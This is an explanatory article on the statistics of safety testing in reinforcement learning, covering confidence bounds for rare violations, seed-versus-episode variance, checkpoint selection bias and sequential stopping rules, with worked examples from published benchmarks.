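# How Many Seeds and Episodes It Takes to Support a Claim About Rare Safety Violations

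## Seeds, episodes and the safety claims drawn from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which goes up when something undesirable happens, such as a collision or a moment over a speed limit. The aim is a policy with high reward and low cost.

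Researchers usually support the claim that a method is safe by training it a few times and testing each resulting policy on perhaps a hundred runs. That is plenty to spot a policy that crashes in a third of its runs. It is much less clear what such an experiment can show about accidents that happen once in a hundred runs, or once in ten thousand, and the answer depends on what the researchers mean by "safe".

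### How the experiment runs

The researcher starts with a method, meaning a complete training procedure with all its settings fixed, and uses it to train a policy from scratch S times. Each training run gets a different seed, the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes the random choices in that run. (Researchers also call the run itself a "seed", as in "we trained five seeds".) The researcher then stops the learning, runs each of the S policies from start to finish m times, and records the total reward and total cost of each of these test runs, which are called episodes. The raw result is a table of S × m costs, grouped by seed, but published papers often report only an average.

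*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, trained each method with ten seeds for 500 million steps and tested the final policies on 128 episodes. It called a policy safe when its episode cost stayed below 25. Other studies are smaller. For example, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used 100 test episodes per policy and three seeds for most of its results.

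*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists the usual reasons why two runs of the same method differ. The neural network starts from random weights, the agent explores by trying random actions, the training code draws random batches of past experience, and the environment may also behave randomly. Graphics processors add a little noise that a seed does not control. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone built a version of one well-known algorithm with all of these sources switched off, then switched them back on one at a time, training five networks on the Atari game Breakout each time. A single source was enough to change performance substantially. Because an agent generates its own training data, a small early difference between two runs leads to different experiences, and learning from those experiences makes the runs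 differ more.

The drift may not show up in the reward, which is a problem for safety. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) points out that policies with similar final returns can still behave differently and fail in different ways.

Testing has its own randomness, separate from that of training. The policy no longer changes once training has stopped, but Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, note that the same policy will still earn different returns from run to run when the environment is noisy. The starting position, the layout of obstacles or the simulated world's response to an action may vary. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random. If nothing varies, extra episodes add no information. In a fully deterministic Atari game, a policy that always takes its top-ranked action will play every episode identically,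 so Nagarajan and colleagues gave each of their 100 test episodes a different starting state.

So more episodes tell us more about the policy under test. They tell us nothing about the policy that another seed would have produced.

### The cost budget

The standard mathematical model here is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given the action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cost budget d, and asks for the policy π that solves

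$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C(\tau)\big] \le d .$$

Here τ is one episode under the policy, R(τ) is its total reward, C(τ) is its total cost, and 𝔼 is the average over all episodes the policy could produce. In the speed-limit tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, each step over the speed limit adds one to the total cost, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and d is 25. A policy can therefore speed for an average of 25 steps per episode and still satisfy the constraint.

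Tomilin and colleagues describe constraining the expected cost as the most widely adopted formulation in the field. Part of its appeal is convenience. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in one weighted sum and use its existing methods. This is a good reason to use average cost in training, but a weaker reason to use it to judge safety.

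### Four meanings of "safe"

In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. The table below shows whether the policy satisfies four claims that the word "safe" might stand for. A violation is an episode that breaks the stated safety condition, which here is that the total cost stays within a budget of 25. The 1% limit on the violation rate (the probability that an episode is a violation) is an assumption for illustration.

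| Claim | Requirement | This policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost within budget | Mean cost at most 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Violation rate below a limit | At most 1% of episodes over 25 | 10% | No |
| Low CVaR | Mean cost of the worst 10% at most 25 | 100 | No |
| No violation ever | No episode over 25 | One in ten is over | No |

CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is a measure from finance: the average outcome in the worst stated fraction of cases. (Estimating it from a small sample is harder than the definition suggests.)

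The policy passes on the average because an average lets many safe runs balance out rare catastrophes, a general problem that *SteinGate* (2026) describes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example where such a policy is optimal under an average limit. At each step an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If the limit on average damage is c, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1+c) at every step. By direct calculation, when c = 5, about 17% of episodes do no damage and about 13% do more than twice the limit. Trained policies show the same gap between the average and the worst episodes. On PointPush1, a simulated navigation task full of hazards, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 20 for their method, OQ-SAC, which was within the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes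 averaged 204.

A policy can also satisfy one of the other three claims without satisfying another. If only one episode in 100 had a cost of 100 and the rest had none, the worst ten episodes would average 10, so the policy would pass the CVaR test despite a violation rate of 1%. The violation rate also depends on how the researcher defines a violation. A policy that takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode has a violation rate of zero if the condition is "cost at most 25", and of 100% if the condition is "no unsafe step".

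Robotics often calls for a limit on the violation rate. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They want to keep the probability of a collision during an episode below a set level, and they stress that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cumulative cost. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of entering an unsafe state at some point in an episode is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a strict enough budget guarantees a low violation rate. Budgets in common practice are much looser than this requires. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% this way would take an average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps per episode. A budget of 25 guarantees nothing about the violation rate, because a probability can never exceed 1.

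"No violation ever" is the most demanding of the four formulations. It requires the constraint to hold with probability one, or "almost surely". *Saute RL* (2022) calls this much stronger than constraints on the average or on CVaR. Wachi and colleagues observe that policies under such strict constraints usually earn less reward, and they say the choice of formulation depends on the level of safety the problem needs. That seems right, provided the experiment then tests the chosen formulation. A low average cost is not evidence that the other three are satisfied unless the average is tiny.

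### One policy or the whole method

Each of the four claims can be about a single trained policy or about the method that produced it. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an agent to one rat in a maze study and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. Observing one rat is not enough to describe the subspecies.

Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC with five seeds on the walking task Walker2d and computed the worst-10% cost of each policy. Four policies were under the budget of 25, and the fifth was over it at 28.3. The average over the five seeds was 10.7, so a paper that reported only this average could have called the method safe. Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe only if every seed passes, so theirs failed on this task.

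Someone about to deploy one of the other four policies can mostly ignore the fifth. They need to know how their chosen policy behaves, and they can find out by running it on more episodes. If they picked it because it did best in testing, they need fresh episodes, since the original results are biased in its favor. The fifth policy matters more to anyone who plans to train the method again, including a company that retrains whenever its robot's hardware changes, another laboratory that wants to reuse the method, and anyone who reads a benchmark to decide which method to adopt. They will get a new, untested policy, which could turn out like the fifth.

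Even a claim about a method can be ambiguous. If a method's violation rate is 2% averaged over all the policies it could produce, every policy might violate in 2% of episodes, or 80% of policies might never violate while the other 20% violate in 10% of episodes. Someone who plans to train only one policy would want to know which of these is true.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) was written for both researchers and production users, so it measures variation between training runs separately from variation between test runs of a fixed policy. It does this for reward, not cost. In its comparison of robot-control algorithms, SAC was more reliable than its close rival TD3 on every measure taken during training, yet both ranked rather poorly once training had ended and only the test runs varied. An algorithm can therefore do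 well on one kind of reliability without doing well on the other.

### Some statistical terms

Whichever claim we care about, we see only a sample. If a policy commits violations in 2 of 100 test episodes, the observed rate is 2%, but a policy with a true rate of 5% could produce the same result by chance. An upper confidence bound accounts for this uncertainty. It is computed from the data by a rule chosen so that, if many teams repeated the study and applied the rule, the bound would be at least as high as the true rate in a stated share of those studies, typically 95%.

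The 95% in a 95% upper bound describes the rule that produces the bound. People very often misapply it to the result, reading a bound of 7% as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 7%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, emphasise that the percentage applies to a long series of intervals from valid studies, not to any single interval. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this sort of misreading in every group, from students to people with substantial statistical training. Validity also matters, because if the test episodes are easier than the situations the policy will meet in use, the bound applies only to the violation rate in easy episodes.

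A false positive is a finding of a difference or problem that does not exist. For example, *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two algorithms on a simulated running task with five seeds each. Two standard tests both show a significant difference, although the algorithms perform the same. A false negative is a failure to detect a difference or problem that does exist. In safety testing, a false negative is usually the more serious error because it lets a dangerous policy pass.

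Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference or problem of a stated size when it exists. If a policy violates in one episode out of ten and we test it on ten independent episodes, we will see at least one violation about 65% of the time. The power is therefore about 65%, and the chance of a false negative is about 35%. Because power depends on the size of the problem, we would nearly always miss a policy that violates in one episode out of a thousand if we ran the same ten-episode test.

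### A running example

In a hypothetical study of ordinary design, a team has a new method for steering a simulated robot around obstacles. It trains the method with five seeds, a number that Nagarajan and colleagues described as common in 2018, and tests each of the five policies on 100 episodes. An episode counts as a violation if the robot touches an obstacle. The robot touches none in all 500 episodes, and the team writes that its method is safe.

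How often might one of these policies still hit something after 100 clean episodes? Can the team add the episodes together and say it tested the method 500 times, or only five? What should someone who trains a sixth policy expect? If the team had also recorded costs, how much could it learn from 100 episodes about the worst tenth of those costs, or the worst thousandth? If a rival method, tested in the same way, touched an obstacle twice in its 500 episodes, would that be a reason to prefer the new one?

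## What a clean test shows about one trained policy

One of the five policies in the running example completed 100 episodes without touching an obstacle. A policy that touches one in every 200 episodes would produce the same clean record about 61% of the time, so the record doesn't prove that the policy never hits anything. It does rule out high violation rates, and we can calculate how high.

### The rule of three

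If the policy has violation rate p and the episodes are independent, each episode is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 100 episodes the bound is 2.95%.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. They recommended it for samples of more than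 30 patients. With only ten episodes, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

For a different confidence level, the 3 becomes ln(1/δ), where δ is the error rate we accept. At 99% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 4.6. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to software and finds that ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion would take roughly three billion clean runs.

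To calculate the probability that the policy's rate is below 3%, we would need a prior, which states how likely each rate was before the test. Jovanovic and Levy (1997) proposed a Bayesian version of the rule, 3/(n + b), in which the prior acts like b extra clean episodes, but choosing b is difficult. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when no events have been observed. We calculate that two standard choices, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, put the 95% limit after 100 clean episodes at 2.9% and 1.9%. The article recommends using real prior information and stating it openly. That makes sense for a team's own decisions, but a reader who doubts the team's prior can still use the 3% limit.

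### When there are one or two violations

The same reasoning works when the test is not quite clean. If k of the n episodes are violations, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, also called the exact bound. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. For 100 episodes, the one-sided 95% bound is 4.7% with one violation and 6.2% with two. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side, so its upper end is higher, at 3.6% for a clean test and 7.0% for two violations. Papers should state which kind they use.

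A team can also solve the formula for the number of episodes it needs to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than a chosen limit.

| Limit on the violation rate | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Allowing one violation raises the number of episodes required by more than half, and allowing two more than doubles it. The team has to choose before the test how many violations to allow, for reasons explained below.

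### Why the textbook interval fails

Many people would compute something else here. The interval that most introductory courses teach takes the observed rate p̂ and adds a multiple of its standard error:

$$\hat p + z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n},$$

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. If there are no violations, p̂ is zero, the standard error is zero, and the upper bound is zero. With one violation in 100 the formula gives 2.6%, against an exact 4.7%. A policy with a true rate of 0.5% has a clean record in 61% of 100-episode tests, so this "95%" bound would fall below the truth at least 61% of the time.

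The formula approximates the distribution of the observed rate with a bell curve around the true rate. Bai and Lam (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, explain that the quality of this approximation depends on np, the expected number of events, so a test with a very large n can still be too small if the event is rare enough. They simulated a one-in-a-million event with five million samples per repetition, which gives five expected events. The textbook 95% interval contained the true probability in only about 87% of repetitions, while the exact interval contained it in 98%. With 30 expected events, the textbook interval reached 93%.

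Bai and Lam point out that it is circular to use the number of observed events to decide whether the textbook formula is accurate enough, because inferring the expected count from the observed count relies on a similar approximation. They recommend the exact interval when the stated confidence must hold. That interval is somewhat wider than necessary, which seems a minor drawback in a safety test.

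### How often a dangerous policy passes

The same expression gives the test's power. A policy with violation rate p completes n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n, so the test detects it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True violation rate | Passes 100 episodes | Passes 299 | Passes 2,995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
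| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 74% |

The 100-episode test in the running example is good at catching a policy that crashes once in 20 episodes on average. More than a third of the time, it misses a policy that crashes once in 100 episodes, and it is nearly useless for detecting much rarer crashes.

Requiring zero violations also fails many acceptable policies. If the limit is 1% and a policy's true violation rate is 0.5%, the policy passes the 299-episode clean test only 22% of the time. Allowing up to two violations in 628 episodes raises this to 39%, and it raises the pass rate for a policy with a 0.1% violation rate from 74% to 97%. The risk of passing a policy at the 1% limit stays at 5%.

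Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the same problem as a question of evidence. Kaur's prompts are designed to make a language model produce harmful output, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose we are unsure whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any change. One harmful output in 520 multiplies them by 1.54. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is the stronger evidence and cuts the odds by a factor of about 14. The strength of a clean result as evidence therefore depends on how often we would have expected to see a harmful output.

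### Showing that one policy is safer than another

A comparison needs far more data than a simple limit. Suppose policy 1 has violation rate p₁, policy 2 has a lower rate p₂, and we test each on n episodes. The difference between the two observed rates has variance [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. To detect the difference reliably, we need it to be several standard errors wide. Solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

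For a one-sided 5% false-positive rate z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power z_β is 0.842.

With rates of 1% and 0.5%, n is about 3,700 episodes per policy. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05% it is about 37,000. In both cases we expect around 37 violations from the worse policy and 18 from the better one. It takes about 55 violations in total to tell two policies apart when one is twice as safe as the other, and rarer violations simply take longer to collect. (The formula uses the bell-curve approximation too, which is tolerable with counts this large.)

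In the running example, the rival method touched an obstacle twice in 500 episodes and the new method never did. This is weak evidence that the new method is safer, even under the most favourable assumption, that each set of 500 episodes came from a single policy. If the two policies were equally safe, each violation would be equally likely to come from either one, so both would come from the rival about a quarter of the time. The rival would need five violations to the new policy's none for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

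### What the bound assumes

All of these numbers are valid only if the episodes are independent. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a humanoid robot, starts three of its tasks from the same state every time. For one of these, closing a dishwasher, AI coding agents wrote six control programs, and each scored either 0 or 100 out of 100. This is what we would expect if the 100 episodes were copies of one episode. In that case n is really 1, and the upper bound after a clean record is 95%.

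Episodes can also differ in detail while sharing a hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, and shows that its bound fails when one hidden variable decides the outcome of every attempt in a series. Similarly, a robot's camera might be badly calibrated in one session out of 20, causing a crash in every episode of that session. If the robot never crashes otherwise, a test within a single session will come out clean 95% of the time, however many episodes it has. The remedy is to spread the episodes over many sessions.

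The situations in the test must also match those in deployment. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, tested a navigation policy on 10,000 episodes and found that it exceeded its cost budget in 2.1% of them, with an upper bound of 2.4%. After they added moderate random noise to its sensor readings, it exceeded the budget in 11.2%. The bound was correct for clean sensors but far too low for noisy ones, and running more episodes with clean sensors would not have fixed this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between test and deployment the "transport assumption" and note that the test does not check it.

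A test can mix situations as long as the team states the mixture. If one policy completes 100 clean episodes in each of five rooms, the bound for each room is 3%, but all 500 episodes together give a bound of 0.6% on its average rate across the rooms. Averaging the five separate bounds would still give 3%, which is needlessly pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this build-up of pessimism as a shortcoming of the rule of three.

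### Choosing the checkpoint

Training usually produces a series of saved policies, called checkpoints, and someone has to pick one. According to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many implementations return the last one. Another practice is to test every checkpoint and report the best result. That score is too high because the checkpoint was chosen partly for happening to get easy episodes.

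Zhang and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints from each training run on 100 episodes each. The best checkpoint's average success rate was 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher than that of the last five, depending on the method. Some of the gap reflects policies getting worse late in training rather than luck. On the dishwasher task, one method fell from a peak of 97% to 27%. But choosing whether to report the best checkpoint or the last five can still reverse a ranking. On moving a plate, one imitation-learning method led another by 70% to 67% on best checkpoints and trailed it by 60% to 62% on the last five.

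Selecting a checkpoint for its clean record greatly weakens that record as evidence. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 3% and that each one is tested on its own 100 independent episodes. Any particular checkpoint has a 4.8% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record is 62%. A team that picks this checkpoint and applies the rule of three will report an upper bound of 3% with very little evidence to support it.

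The simplest remedy is to run fresh episodes on the chosen checkpoint. Another is to raise the bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) considers M possible events, some of which have not yet occurred after n observations. It gives ln(M/α)/n as a bound that holds for all the unseen events at once, where α is the accepted error rate. If we treat each checkpoint's violations as one of these events, 20 checkpoints with 100 episodes each give a bound of 6% instead of 3%. M has to be the number of checkpoints tested, and Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only those with clean records makes the bound too low. Reaching a 1% limit this way would take about 600 episodes for each of the 20 checkpoints, or 12,000 in all, compared with 299 for a fresh test of the chosen checkpoint.

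Searching for the best checkpoint may not be worthwhile. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, selected language model checkpoints on one set of mathematics questions and scored them on another. Choosing by accuracy beat keeping the final checkpoint by 0.01 percentage points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. I would not apply this result to reinforcement learning, where late collapses like the one on the dishwasher task do happen, but it is a reason to check that selection helps before using it.

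### Stopping early

The bounds so far also assume that the team fixed the number of episodes in advance. Suppose it plans 299 episodes to show a rate below 1%, but extends the test to 473 after one violation and to 628 after a second. Each step uses a correct number from the table, but a policy with a true rate of exactly 1% now has three chances to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6% with one extension and 9.3% with two. *AnyRank* (2026) identifies this effect as the source of many common forms of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.

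Stopping at the first violation and failing the policy is always safe, because it never helps a bad policy pass. It also saves a lot of time, since a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten fails after about ten episodes on average. Another safe plan is to keep testing until a fixed number of violations has occurred. Bai and Lam give an exact interval for this design. In their simulations, sampling until the fifth event gave almost exactly 95% coverage.

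A sequential test allows the team to look at the results after every episode. Suppose the team wants to show that a policy's violation rate is below 1% and expects it to be about 0.5%. The team starts with a score of 1. After each clean episode, it multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, the probability of a clean episode at the expected rate divided by the probability at the limit. After each violation, it multiplies the score by 0.005/0.01, or one half. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore stop and claim a rate below 1% as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 595 episodes with no violations, and each violation adds about 140 more.

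So the freedom to stop at any time costs 296 extra episodes if the test is clean. In return, a violation causes a delay and does not force the team to start again. The cost depends heavily on the method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an anytime bound that adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

to the observed rate. This is easy to compute, but it takes no advantage of the fact that rare events vary little. By direct calculation, a clean test would need about 32,000 episodes to bring this bound down to 1% at δ = 0.05.

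Sequential methods can also compare two policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) showed in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that rerunning an ordinary fixed-size test as each result arrives pushes the false-positive rate above its limit. In their method, STEP, the evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an accepted false-positive rate. A computer then works out whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts. The total chance of a false positive may grow a little with each trial but never exceeds the accepted rate.

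One of their comparisons is close to the rare-event case. Two simulated robot policies had success rates of 0% and 3% over 500 trials each, and STEP reached a decision after 225 trials per policy at a 1% error rate. Two other sequential methods needed 329 and 417. In a harder comparison on a real robot, with success rates of 68% and 76%, no method reached a decision within 100 trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports savings of 25% to 35% from sequential testing in one set of robot comparisons. Savings of that size are worthwhile, but cutting 37,000 episodes by a third still leaves about 25,000.

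### CORE-RL: a worked acceptance test

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for a buyer who receives a trained policy from a vendor and cannot look inside it. They count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget. Without the goal condition, a policy could look safe by ending every episode early. The buyer runs 10,000 episodes in each test condition, computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate, and accepts the policy only if the bound is at most 5%. The confidence level is 90% across all nine noise settings together, so each bound is computed at about 99%.

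They trained four algorithms on three simulated tasks, which gave 12 policies. Without added noise, two passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which penalises cost during training. One controlled a four-legged robot and failed in 0.8% of episodes, with a bound of 1.0%. The other, the navigation policy mentioned above, failed in 2.9%, with a bound of 3.3%. A third TRPO-Lagrangian policy, which drove a simulated car, failed in 4.6% of episodes. That is under the 5% limit, but its bound was 5.1%, so CORE-RL rejected it. This is the right decision for a safety test, although a larger test might have cleared the policy.

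The four-legged robot never exceeded its cost budget in 10,000 noise-free test episodes, which gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on that kind of failure. A 100-episode test could not give a bound nearly this low. However, the meaning of the result depends on the budget. GS and colleagues trained the cost-limited policies with a limit of 25 but set the budget in the main tests at 100. When they applied a budget of 25 to the four-legged robot under small disturbances, the average upper bound on its failure rate rose from 3% to 80%.

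GS and colleagues also calculate how small a test could be. To show a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence, a single test needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. With 100 failures it needs 2,275, because a policy that fails 4.4% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that fails 5% of the time. They suggest saving effort by starting small and adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. With ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds, this brings back the stopping problem, which a sequential bound would fix. A buyer who used the ordinary bounds and moved from 45 to 77 to 105 episodes would accept a policy with a true failure rate of 5% about 18% of the time, instead of 10%.

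GS and colleagues used a single training seed for each algorithm and task, so their verdicts apply to these 12 policies, not to the four algorithms.

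## Why a claim about a method needs many seeds

When the team in the running example claims that its method is safe, the claim covers every policy the method could produce, including those the team never trained. The evidence is 500 clean episodes from five policies. Pooling the episodes and applying the zero-violation formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the method's violation rate, but this treats each episode as an independent draw from the method, and the team drew only five policies.

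### Two levels of chance

Training with seed i produces a policy with violation rate p_i. Across all possible seeds, these rates have mean μ, which is the method's violation rate, and variance σ²_seed. We then test each policy for m episodes, each of which has a violation with probability p_i. A policy's episodes are independent given p_i, but we don't know p_i, so a violation in one episode suggests that the policy's rate is high and makes us expect more violations in its other episodes.

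The team estimates μ by the share of violations among all S × m episodes. The variance of this estimate has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{S\,m}.$$

Extra episodes shrink only the second part. Even if unlimited episodes gave the team each policy's exact rate, the team would still have a sample of just five rates, so the first part would remain.

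The variance of a single episode's outcome, taken over both seeds and episodes, is μ(1 − μ). The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of this that comes from differences between seeds:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

It is 0 if every policy has the same violation rate, and 1 if every policy violates either always or never. The rest of the variance, (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ), comes from the episodes. Substituting both parts into the first formula gives

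$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{S\,m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The fraction in front is the variance we would have with S × m independent episodes. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which grouping episodes within seeds increases that variance. Dividing S × m by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would give an equally precise estimate of μ.

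A small ρ can produce a large design effect because the formula multiplies it by about m, the number of episodes per seed. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents to pick up a ball on grid maps, using 30 seeds for each of two types of neural network. From the variances published for the simpler network, we calculate that ρ for success would be about 0.013 if every episode had a new map. The design effect would then be 2.3 at 100 episodes per seed and 14 at 1,000.

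The same problem arises wherever tests come in groups. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic language model. The card reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. For one of those four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful, but the card gave no total count of harmful responses. A reader can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

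### A method with a few bad seeds

Suppose 10% of seeds produce policies that violate a safety constraint in 1% of episodes, and the other 90% produce policies that never do. The method's average violation rate is 0.1%. The variance between seeds is 0.1 × 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000009, so the intraclass correlation ρ is about 0.009. The design effect is 1.9 at 100 episodes per seed and 10 at 1,000.

With five seeds, the probability that none produces a bad policy is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, running more episodes will never reveal a violation. The table compares this method with one whose policies all have a violation rate of 0.1%, so both methods have the same average violation rate.

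| Test of five seeds | All clean, 10% bad seeds | All clean, identical policies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes each | 72% | 61% |
| 1,000 episodes each | 59% | 0.7% |

With 100 episodes per seed, the two methods produce similar results. With 1,000, the method with identical policies almost certainly shows a violation, while the method with bad seeds still shows no violations more than half the time. For the method with bad seeds, the extra episodes make the pooled 95% upper bound tighter but less reliable. After 5,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.06%, which is below the true average of 0.1%, so it is too low at least 59% of the time.

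The team needs 29 seeds to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad seed. It also has to detect the bad policy, which would complete 100 test episodes without a violation 37% of the time. Accounting for both, a 95% chance of seeing a violation takes 46 seeds at 100 episodes each, or 30 seeds at 300 episodes each.

Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on a simulated task called PuddleWorld and found that about 5% of runs did very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including no bad runs. One of their sets of ten included none, so it overstated average performance and understated the variation. About 20 runs were enough to show the variation in this example, but that took some luck, since 20 runs have a 36% chance of including no bad runs. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

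Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Cliff World, a small subset of agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately. They warn that the interquartile mean, a popular summary that drops the best and worst quarters of the runs, would remove such agents from the results. Dropping them is sensible for measuring how a typical run performs, but the purpose of a safety study is to find them.

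### What five clean seeds can rule out

We can avoid modelling the rates by counting seeds instead of episodes. A seed is unsafe if its policy's violation rate is above some limit, and f is the fraction of unsafe seeds among all the seeds the team could have used. If the tests are long enough to classify each policy correctly, the probability that all S seeds test as safe is (1 − f)^S. This is the formula for a clean test with seeds in place of episodes, so if all S seeds test as safe, the 95% upper bound on f is 1 − 0.05^(1/S).

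| Seeds, all safe | Upper bound on the fraction of unsafe seeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if five seeds all produce safe policies, the method could still produce an unsafe policy almost half the time. For someone training a sixth policy, this is much less reassuring than a bound of 0.6%.

The 45% figure is still too generous to the team, because an unsafe policy can pass a test of m episodes by luck. Once we allow for this, the bound on the fraction of seeds with a rate above p₀ becomes

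$$f \le \frac{1-0.05^{1/S}}{1-(1-p_0)^m}.$$

With five seeds and 100 clean episodes each, up to 71% of seeds could have a violation rate above 1%. For rates above 0.5%, the formula gives more than 100%, so the experiment sets no limit on the share of seeds with such rates. With 1,000 clean episodes each, the bound for rates above 1% falls to 45%, and only more seeds can lower it further.

### Bounds on the average rate

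The bound on the method's average rate depends on how much the policies differ. If the policies are all identical, the pooled bound of 0.6% is correct. If instead every unsafe policy violates in every episode, the average rate equals the fraction of unsafe seeds, and the bound is 45%. Without any assumption about how the rates vary, 45% is the best bound available from five clean seeds.

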